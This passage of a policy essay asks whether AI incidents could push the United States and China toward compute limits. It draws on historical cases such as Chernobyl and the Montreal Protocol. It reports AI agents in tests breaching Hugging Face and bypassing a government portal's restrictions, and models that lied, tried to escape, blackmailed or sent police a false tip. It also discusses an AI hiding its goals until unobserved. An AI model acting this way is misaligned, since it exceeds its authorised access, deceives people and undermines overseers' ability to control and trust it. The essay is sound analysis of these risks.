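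Even the duty to report was weaker than many governments wanted. The Netherlands asked states to report any accident that required emergency measures outside the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), but the conference set such proposals aside. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". France and Italy worried that a government could decide for itself whether a release was significant, and so delay reporting it, as Moscow had. But the head of the Soviet delegation said Moscow was late because it had failed to grasp how serious the accident was, and a legal duty to report might not have prevented that.

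Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted to go beyond reporting and proposed compulsory safety standards for reactors, with inspections. The IAEA had already published 60 safety codes and guides that could have served as a basis, but when it surveyed its members in 1983, only nine countries said they had officially endorsed them or made them a legal requirement. After Chernobyl, the United States and many others argued that compulsory standards and inspections would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and do little good. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) found that compliance was still voluntary five years after the accident.

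States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It commits its members to a high level of safety, but Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, says it has no specific technical benchmarks and no means of compelling members to comply. Members report every three years and criticise each other's reports. In 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, Japan reported that it had implemented the convention.

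In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, and more than 160,000 people fled, according to The Japan Times (2015). Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's standards and reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States refused, again on grounds of sovereignty. Six months after the accident, the IAEA's members endorsed an Action Plan. The plan covers 12 areas of safety, according to the IAEA, but lets inspectors visit a plant only "upon request" (DW, *'Too weak'*, 2011).

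Switzerland tried again in 2013 with an amendment to the 1994 convention. It would have required states to design reactors to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and to apply the same objective to existing plants. Hibbs reports that countries with old reactors, especially the United States, feared having to close them. At a conference in February 2015, the members could not agree on the amendment, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Instead, they adopted a declaration in which they asked for safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

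The United States and China both refused compulsory foreign reviews of civilian nuclear power stations, which hold few secrets compared with a leading AI laboratory. But they also had much less to gain from those reviews than from a compute agreement. A badly run reactor in China poses little threat to Americans, whereas the case for a compute agreement rests on a danger that would reach both countries.

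### The ozone hole

The ozone treaty is the strongest example of a shock followed by real limits. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

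States signed a first agreement on the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985. It provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but no controls, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. In September 1987 states signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it into a phase-out and raised the number of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. By 2018 the protocol had halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

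Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists then considered the hole an anomaly, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel established that CFCs and related chemicals were destroying the ozone over Antarctica.

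IISD nevertheless credits the ozone hole with spurring states on. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) offers a way to reconcile the two accounts by calling the hole a political trigger, even if it wasn't a scientific one, because the image of a hole alarmed the press and the public in a way that a declining trend could not. That seems right, since voters had heard of the hole even though negotiators could not cite it as proof.

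The substitutes were also less ready than people often assume. DuPont, the American company that dominated the market, had stopped funding research on alternatives in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for them. It still had a head start, because in 1980 it had patented a way to make the leading substitute, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. By 1986 the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years.

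DuPont's financial interest changed. Ordinary CFCs earned it little, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. European producers resisted for longer. Benedick's team came across an official European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. AI so far has no obvious equivalent to DuPont, because nobody has a safer product ready that would become profitable if governments banned more capable models.

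The ozone talks are also a partial exception to the results of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, in which groups that didn't know the threshold for catastrophe failed to prevent it. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without visible effect before it crossed a threshold nobody had predicted. The negotiators agreed without knowing where the threshold was. They could start with a limit industry could bear, and the treaty set up expert panels to reassess the science and recommend changes, a procedure the Geneva experts of 1958 had lacked.

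### Epidemics

SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in early 2003 and killed nearly 800 people before health authorities contained it that July. Chinese officials had concealed early cases. World Health Organization (WHO) members had been discussing a revision of the International Health Regulations since 1995, and after SARS they finished it within two years. The revision added a reporting rule, like the one adopted after Chernobyl. It binds governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

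The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. The WHO declared an emergency only in August 2014, months after the outbreak became known. It reorganised its emergency work in response to criticism of the delay, but states signed no new treaty.

COVID-19 killed millions and disrupted economies worldwide. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020. In December 2021 its members agreed to negotiate a treaty. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The United States, which had announced it was leaving the WHO, stayed out of the agreement and rejected the amendments. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. The members left the hardest subject, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

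The pandemic was the largest disaster in this set, but it took the longest to produce an agreement, and that agreement doesn't limit any dangerous activity. One reason may be that the United States and China disagreed bitterly about the pandemic's origin. Restricting risky research would be the obvious remedy if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but governments should look at the wildlife trade if it came from animals. Because the two countries didn't agree on the cause, they didn't agree on which activity to restrict. Governments could still agree to prepare for the next pandemic, because preparation makes sense whatever caused the last one.

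### Cuba and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and over the next thirteen days the two countries came close to war. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

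In August 1962, before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a ban on the same three kinds of test, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A year later, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a similar text in less than two weeks. The terms had hardly changed, but the Soviet Union was now willing to accept them, which suggests that the crisis mattered.

Other things had changed too. Moscow was breaking with Beijing, which opposed the treaty. The public had also been alarmed about fallout since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the treaty had been signed in 1955, historians would probably say that test prompted it.

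Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but, as at Geneva, the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. During the winter after the crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, and neither side would move further. The treaty therefore covers the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

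Underground testing continued, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Verifying a limit on AI training runs would be more like verifying a limit on underground tests than on atmospheric ones.

### The atomic bomb in 1946

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the danger of atomic weapons at least as clearly as any later accident. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The Soviet Union agreed in December to back a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946 in its first resolution.

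On 14 June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining to running reactors, and license and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

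Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

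Both governments understood what the weapon could do, but neither believed that it was dangerous regardless of who held it. Washington trusted itself with a temporary monopoly, which Stalin saw as the danger. He had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945 and had good reason to expect it to succeed. Accepting the plan would have meant letting foreign inspectors into a closed country and stopping work on the bomb, while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage and their know-how permanently. The follower faces the same problem in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a pause preserves the leader's advantage.

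### Testing the five conditions

The table scores each proposed agreement against the five conditions. It lists some events twice because governments accepted one proposal and rejected another. The scores are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Proposal | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Incentives aligned | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | New | Yes | Expected | No | On paper | Nothing |
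| Ban on tests above ground, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limit |
| Ban on underground tests, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Little | No | Inspections disputed | Nothing |
| Emergency-help treaty after Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines |
| Reporting after Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding duty to report |
| Reactor standards after Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Voluntary guidelines |
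| Limits on CFCs, 1987 | Yes | No | Expected | Mostly | Five years off | Binding limit |
| Reporting after SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding duty to report |
| Reactor standards after Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Voluntary plan |
| New treaty after Ebola | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Nothing |
| Pandemic treaty after COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Duties to prepare |

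States can agree on a binding limit without clear attribution, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. An established institution is not enough to secure one. The IAEA was available after every reactor accident, but its members used it to agree only on what they were already prepared to accept.

The two proposals after Chernobyl make the most useful comparison because they concerned the same accident, with the same known cause and path of fallout across Europe, and the same agency handled both and had prepared texts for both. Within months, states accepted a duty to report accidents, but they refused binding reactor standards. The proposals differed in the burden they placed on governments. Reporting requires very little of a government until it has an accident, whereas common standards might have closed some of its power stations and would have brought in inspectors.

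The test ban allows a similar but weaker comparison. Underground explosions were harder to verify, but they also spread far less fallout, so the public cared less about them. Either difference could explain why they were not banned.

The list of five should probably also include verification. Neither of the two cases with binding limits required rivals to admit inspectors. Atmospheric nuclear tests could be detected from abroad. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production, which came from a small number of companies, and members restrict trade with countries that stay out. Rivals have since accepted intrusive inspections, for example under the START treaties, but not immediately after a shock.

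Aligned incentives appear in every case where states accepted a binding limit or a duty to report, but they explain nothing if the only sign of alignment is that states signed. The Chernobyl record offers an independent check, because the United States had sought an assistance treaty from 1981 to 1984 and failed. According to GAO, many countries had thought that such a convention would intrude on their national jurisdiction, and the accident changed that view. A shock can therefore create some of the political support that the list treats as a precondition, although Chernobyl did not do so for reactor standards.

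The sample contains only nine shocks, counting Hiroshima, and only two of them preceded binding limits on the dangerous activity. Even if the nine were a fair sample, and every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 7% to 56%. Two successes are also too few to show which conditions matter. If none of the five conditions mattered, and each was present in half of all cases by chance, the probability that at least one would be present in both successes would still be 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%.

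These cases are also a biased sample. They are famous, and people remember an accident partly because a treaty followed it, so accidents seem to lead to agreements more often than they do. Looking only at accidents also leaves out agreements that were reached without one. In 1959, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed a treaty that banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. The treaty also lets members inspect each other's stations at any time, which neither superpower would then have allowed at home.

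## What kind of AI incident could change governments' minds?

An AI accident would give governments less direct evidence than a reactor meltdown does. After a meltdown, regulators can examine the same kind of reactor they are arguing about, but the AI systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. Until they do, any accident will involve a weaker system, and governments will have to judge what its failure implies about stronger ones.

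A useful warning shot must make the larger danger credible and be recoverable, meaning that governments can still contain the harm and prevent the larger catastrophe. These requirements conflict. A chatbot lying to a tester is easy to recover from, but few ministers will change policy because of it. An AI system that took over a country's armed forces would convince everybody, but by then it might be too late to stop it.

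*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book calling for a halt, argues that the worst systems would give no warning. A hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that let people switch it off, so a disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI. Danger also need not grow in proportion to ability, so weaker systems may not cause proportionally smaller disasters first. The argument is weaker if abilities grow in small steps rather than a jump, because some systems should then be capable enough to do real damage but too weak to keep people from stopping them.

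The timing of an incident also matters. Scher and Thiergart estimated that most verification methods need years of development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If both estimates are right, an incident in 2027 would come too late for an agreement that depended on those methods, and governments would have to start with something cruder, such as switching off data centres in front of inspectors.

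### Eight criteria

Researchers who favour a halt have listed eight things that a successful warning shot needs. They say it has to be likely enough to be worth planning for and come while prevention is still possible. It should be visceral, so that people who pay no attention to AI feel it. It should also be sudden, because people get used to harm that builds up slowly, and unexpected, because people have no reason to change their minds over an event they fully predicted.

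People must attribute the event to AI. The event must also cause a backlash against AI development, because a shock that increases demand for AI doesn't help people who want less of it. Finally, advocates must have a response ready and be in a position to push for it.

The criteria of likelihood and surprise conflict, because the more likely an event is, the more often experts will have predicted it, and the less it will surprise anyone who listened to them. A likely incident could still surprise ministers who had not listened.

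The attribution criterion is uncomfortable because it requires only that people believe AI was responsible. A false belief might get an agreement signed, but the agreement would be at risk once somebody found the mistake. The Geneva experts of 1958 lost Soviet trust over an honest correction to their data.

### A pandemic, a power cut and a better drone

Suppose a terrorist used AI to help create a new disease. Leading models can already help more people attempt dangerous work with pathogens, and nobody can reliably safeguard models whose weights anyone can download. The outbreak would be horrifying and sudden, but its origin might be hard to establish. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and even about where the 1918 influenza began. A virus designed with the help of AI might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence of AI's role would probably be in the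 AI company's records, but the company may have deleted them or may not want to hand them over.

A pandemic might not turn people against AI, even with proof that AI helped cause it. Laboratories would use AI to look for vaccines, and companies would cite the disaster as a reason to build better AI for defence. Officials would also have little time for AI policy, while AI developers might carry on at nearly full speed.

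An attack on power, water or fuel would be easier to trace to AI. Investigators may notice that an AI agent works much faster than a human hacker, and the company that runs the model may recognise the activity. Past attacks suggest that the public cares more about disruption to daily life than about technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did not tamper with the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

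Such an attack may be less likely to change governments' minds because people already expect it. Films have depicted these attacks and officials have warned of them for decades, and if they get a little worse each year, no single one may stand out. AI companies can also respond that defenders need the same tools as attackers.

Military AI would probably have the weakest effect. Since 2017 the American military has been developing Maven, a system that analyses sensor data and helps to select targets. An estimated 80,000 of its personnel use it, but most of what it does is secret, and it has improved gradually. Governments might be more shocked if AI wrote new software that let ordinary drones defeat ten times their number. Most generals, however, would want the software for themselves. Only a government that knew how far behind it was might prefer a ban, and in Aarne and Petrie's model the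 government that needs convincing is usually the leader.

| Criterion | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure | Leap in military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops | Only if the public sees it |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful | Only if it is a large step |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
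| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Backlash against AI | Unlikely | Doubtful | Unlikely, except in the follower |
| Response ready | Drafts exist, most tools don't | The same | The same |

These grades are rough, and a large enough disaster could change any of them. The bigger problem is that people control the AI in all three cases, so a government could respond by going after terrorists, hackers or enemy drones without concluding that building the systems is itself dangerous. That conclusion is one of the beliefs that a pause motivated by fear of AI requires.

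### How strong must the evidence be?

Aarne and Petrie's formula roughly estimates that a leader with an 80% chance of winning, which values victory at 1.5 times its present situation, prefers restraint once it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. How far an incident moves the leader towards that figure depends on the ratio of the incident's likelihood if racing ends in catastrophe to its likelihood if racing is safe. An incident that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the leader's estimate.

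In odds, a probability of 17% is about 1 to 5. A leader that starts at 2% has odds of 1 to 49, so it needs evidence that multiplies those odds by 49/5, or about 10. A leader that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence that multiplies them by only 9/5, or about 2. In general, restraint is the better choice when the odds of catastrophe are above Wq − 1, where W is the value of winning and q is the chance of winning.

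The table shows the ratio that a leader needs, with q at 80%.

| Belief before the incident | W = 1.5 (must exceed 17%) | W = 2 (must exceed 37.5%) | W = 3 (must exceed 58%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 59 | 139 |
| 2% | 10 | 29 | 69 |
| 5% | 4 | 11 | 27 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 13 |

A leader's opinion before the incident therefore matters as much as the incident. If scientists had already persuaded the leader to raise their estimate from 2% to 10%, a much less dramatic event would be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that if a disaster caused by a fairly stupid AI does lead to a ban on superintelligence, that will probably be because people had already begun to worry about superintelligence.

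The table also shows how a warning can speed up a race. Suppose an incident with a ratio of 3 raises the leader's estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%. If the leader still values winning at 1.5, the value of racing falls from 1.08 to 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.90, and it should prefer an agreement worth 1. But suppose the incident also shows how powerful AI has become, and the leader now values winning at 2. Racing is then worth 1.20, more than before the incident, even though the leader thinks the danger is greater. A rise in W from 1.5 to about 1.67 is enough to make racing worth as much as the agreement.

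Incidents that show a loss of control should therefore make better warnings than incidents that show power. An AI that ignores its developers gives a government some reason to doubt that it could make use of winning the race. Suppose instead that an AI model found a weakness in widely used encryption without escaping or disobeying anyone. The ratio would be close to 1, but the discovery would suggest that whoever leads in AI can read other countries' secrets, so W would rise and the leader would be keener to race. In practice, loss of control and power are hard to separate, because an agent has to be quite skilled to escape from a test environment. After such an escape, one official may conclude that nobody can control the AI, while another may conclude that it would be a useful weapon with better controls.

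### The incidents of 2026

Three disclosures in the second half of 2026 give a first test of how governments react.

The first was the July intrusion into Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the test measured hacking skill and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for it. The agents were looking for the solution to the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it expected such events to become more common. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* later reported that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. OpenAI conceded that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

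This incident is easy to attribute, since the company itself named its models. Kokotajlo regards it as loss of control in the real world. But nobody was hurt, and sceptics could easily blame the reduced safeguards. Some people also responded by favouring more AI. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American models refused to process the data. One of Hugging Face's founders concluded that defenders need wide access to powerful tools within hours. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, said that such breaches were already possible with technology available well outside the leading laboratories. If he is right, a limit on training new models would do little to prevent similar breaches.

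In Washington, President Trump's technology adviser received a briefing and monitored the situation. Within days, members of Congress from both parties had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and a separate bill to require independent security audits (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, which it had still not published in September. Trump had ordered such a framework in June, so the July incident cannot have been the original reason for it.

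The second disclosure came from Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into the systems behind a government health statistics portal. OpenAI was testing the agent by having it research public spending on medicines, and when the portal refused it some of the information, it bypassed the restriction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) notes that this may be the first known case of an AI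 agent hacking a government website.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. He complained to Sam Altman about the delay, warned of legal consequences and said investigations were continuing. Three days later the United States and China published their agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. Albanese's disclosure may not have prompted the agreement, because Bessent had proposed such alerts before Albanese spoke.

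Analysts disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country. A breach like Australia's would meet that standard if it happened in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor the Australian breach would obviously meet that standard, so the two governments might not use the channel for incidents that are still recoverable.

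On 29 September, six technology executives signed the White House accord on internal checks and outside audits. The accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the White House took this light approach while calls for regulation were growing. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety only days after the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

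The third disclosure pushed policy the other way. On 9 October Anthropic told the administration about several earlier incidents. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, and police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The administration responded the same day by telling AI companies that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the new rule directly to Anthropic's disclosure, which makes it the clearest case of an AI incident changing policy that year. The White House named no penalties, but the rule is a step towards the domestic reporting systems that Triolo thinks both governments need before they can warn each other.

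Between July and October, governments mostly acted alone, and they chose reporting rules and voluntary checks that don't limit what anyone may train. Governments made a similar choice after Chernobyl, although nothing in 2026 caused nearly as much harm.

### Will a clearer warning come?

*If Anyone Builds It* gives several reasons to doubt that an AI incident would change governments' minds. By the summer of 2025, AI models had already lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail in laboratory tests, and the public barely responded. Each case was easy to dismiss as rare, contrived or a kind of role-play. Developers have an incentive to play down what they find, even to themselves. When a model later tries a bit harder to escape, it is no longer news, and people may still be treating such attempts as an old story when one succeeds.

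Kokotajlo argues that a very smart AI with the wrong goals could recognise its situation and behave well until it no longer had to. A long period without incidents would then be poor evidence of safety, because safe systems and those hiding their goals would both behave well.

Governments could draw the wrong conclusion even from a dramatic disaster. If somebody tricked an AI into helping with a weapon, the company that made it could argue that the AI had been too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution was to build a smarter one.

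The case for optimism is that a series of small incidents could change governments' minds without a single decisive event. Curi and colleagues describe an administration that felt pressure to act as incidents piled up, and the ones that led to the reporting rule were very small. If incidents are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Nine incidents, each only 1.3 times as likely if racing ends in catastrophe as if it doesn't, would together raise a leader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 2% to above 17%. A leader who started at 10% would need only three to pass 17%.

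But the incidents of 2026 were probably not independent. Several involved similar agents, in similar tests, at the same few companies, and a second incident with the same cause adds little evidence to the first. Because every incident ended without serious harm, a government may also conclude that companies can cope. Each incident would then have a ratio below 1 and make the government less worried. Small warnings seem to lead to small rules, and they could prepare officials for a larger warning by raising the belief officials start from, but nothing in 2026 shows that they can produce a limit on training by themselves.

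A shock can lead to a policy that doesn't logically follow from it. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet the United States later overthrew the government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opening. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that politicians who were prepared could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. This should worry people on both sides of the argument, since officials who want to race to build it could use the same disaster to demand a national crash programme.

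### Blaming a rival

During an attack, people tend to ask who did it before asking which technology made it possible. If an enemy used AI to shut down a country's power grid, the public would be angry with the enemy. The attack would probably be part of a wider crisis, and few governments would propose joint inspections during one.

An accident could also look like an attack. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's network, much as one did in Australia. Chinese investigators would find a skilled intruder that came from the United States. If they assumed that 95% of such intrusions were deliberate, Washington's explanation that it was an accident would give them almost no reason to change that estimate, because Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack.

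A warning sent before Beijing had noticed anything would be worth much more. If Washington would send such a warning after 60% of accidents but only 2% of deliberate operations, receiving one should raise Beijing's estimate that the incident was an accident from 5% to about 61%. These percentages are invented, but they show why speed matters to an incident channel. Presidents can't use a hotline to pass on a warning that a company hasn't given, and in the Australian case OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 30 to tell anyone in the Australian government.

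A government can blame an AI accident on a rival's incompetence even when nobody suspects an attack. Washington might conclude from an accident in a Chinese laboratory that Chinese laboratories are careless, and Beijing might draw the same conclusion about American laboratories from an accident in one of them. Each would then have a new reason to think that the danger depends on who builds the technology, and that its own side should win the race to build it. An accident that happened in both countries, or one that joint investigators traced to a method both use, would be harder to blame on one country's carelessness.

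None of this is a reason to hope for an accident, let alone cause one. People would suffer, and nobody can know beforehand that the damage will be recoverable. An accident might also start a war or make advanced AI look more valuable to governments. *If Anyone Builds It*, one of the strongest calls for a halt, advises against doing nothing and "praying for a minor catastrophe".

Staging an incident would also damage the evidence that governments need. Suppose a certain kind of incident has a 20% chance of happening if racing ends in catastrophe and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is 10, just enough to persuade the leader who starts out believing that catastrophe is 2% likely. If that leader suspects a 5% chance that somebody would fake such an incident if no genuine one happened, the ratio drops to about 3.5, and even a genuine incident raises the leader's belief to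 less than 7%. Exposing one fake could also make governments doubt every genuine warning that followed.

### Strict rules first, exceptions later

After a serious incident, governments might agree that AI is dangerous but have no idea how dangerous. Aarne and Petrie suggest using chips that enforce rules in that situation. At first, the chips would block every computation above a moderate number of operations. The parties would then add exceptions for particular kinds of work as evidence showed they were safe.

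Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet, because the rules can only become looser. A simple way to build one is to make all updates optional. Chip owners would then install new rules only if they allowed something the old ones did not. Owners and governments would not have to fear that a later update would quietly disadvantage them.

The change would take years, because almost none of the world's existing chips would contain the new restrictions. In Aarne and Petrie's scenario, the incident first leads to a pause in all research on the most advanced AI. The new chips go into data centres that run only approved models. Research then moves gradually onto the new chips, and as the rules loosen, nearly all inference comes to run on them too.

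This order suits the political conditions after a shock, since support for strict rules is likely to be strongest in the first months and most people welcome it when rules are relaxed. It also lets governments act before they have located the danger. But if every party has to approve each exception, a follower that prefers a permanent halt could block them all.

There are technical problems too. Better algorithms could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous, and older chips would remain outside the system. Without forced updates, nobody could make owners repair a security flaw in the original software. Aarne and Petrie say it would often be more reasonable to start with loose rules and tighten them if the evidence got worse, which a ratchet rules out. An exception that both governments came to regret would stay in force on every chip whose owner had already installed it.

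## What else must rivals settle before they sign?

Even if Washington and Beijing both became convinced that an uncontrolled AI race could destroy them, they would still have to agree on who may change the limit on computing power, what happens to the American lead, whether foreigners may enter military data centres, what to do about other countries, and how the agreement ends. The American and Soviet governments both feared nuclear war, but they needed nine years of on-and-off negotiation to agree on the START nuclear arms treaty.

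Two proposals address most of these issues. One is MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues. The other is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. It is written as a story, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, an American-Chinese deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving at an agreed pace until it outperforms top human experts in the mid-2030s, and then both countries pause.

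| Issue | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A common ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| Who changes it | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Governments bargain, case by case |
| AI research | Restricted if it makes general-purpose AI more capable | Public, though model weights stay secret |
| New chips | Allowed under monitoring, with a possible cap on output | Many more, built where the rival can reach them |
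| Other countries | Join or lose access to chips | Join with little say and share the gains |
| Duration | Unlimited | About a decade, or longer if safety problems remain |

### Who may move the limit?

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would administer the 10²⁴ FLOP limit and a 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of existing models. The draft includes the second limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can recall those with public weights. The body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. In an emergency, its head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

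A veto over changes to the computing limit favours governments that prefer the current one, but a fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations would after three years achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ when the agreement began. A government that wanted a looser limit could get one by vetoing every reduction, unless the draft's restrictions on research had slowed this progress.

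Plan A has no central regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and each can see what the others allow. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The U.S. president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

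*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's chips, but not how they would decide what to allow. It asks whether the plan would lead to regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness and improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true once a deal exists. But before signing, a government would want to know how decisions could go against it, because the deal would give a rival the power to damage its economy.

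Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would leave the conditions for relaxing the limit until after countries sign. A new organisation would have five years to write them while the limit was in force. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The proposals therefore favour different countries when negotiations stall. MIRI's draft keeps the limit in place, which helps a country that is behind and expects to lose a race. Finke's proposal lets the limit eventually expire, so a country that is ahead and expects to win can get rid of it by continuing to refuse an agreement. Plan A favours whichever government can make the more frightening threat.

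### Publish the research or restrict it?

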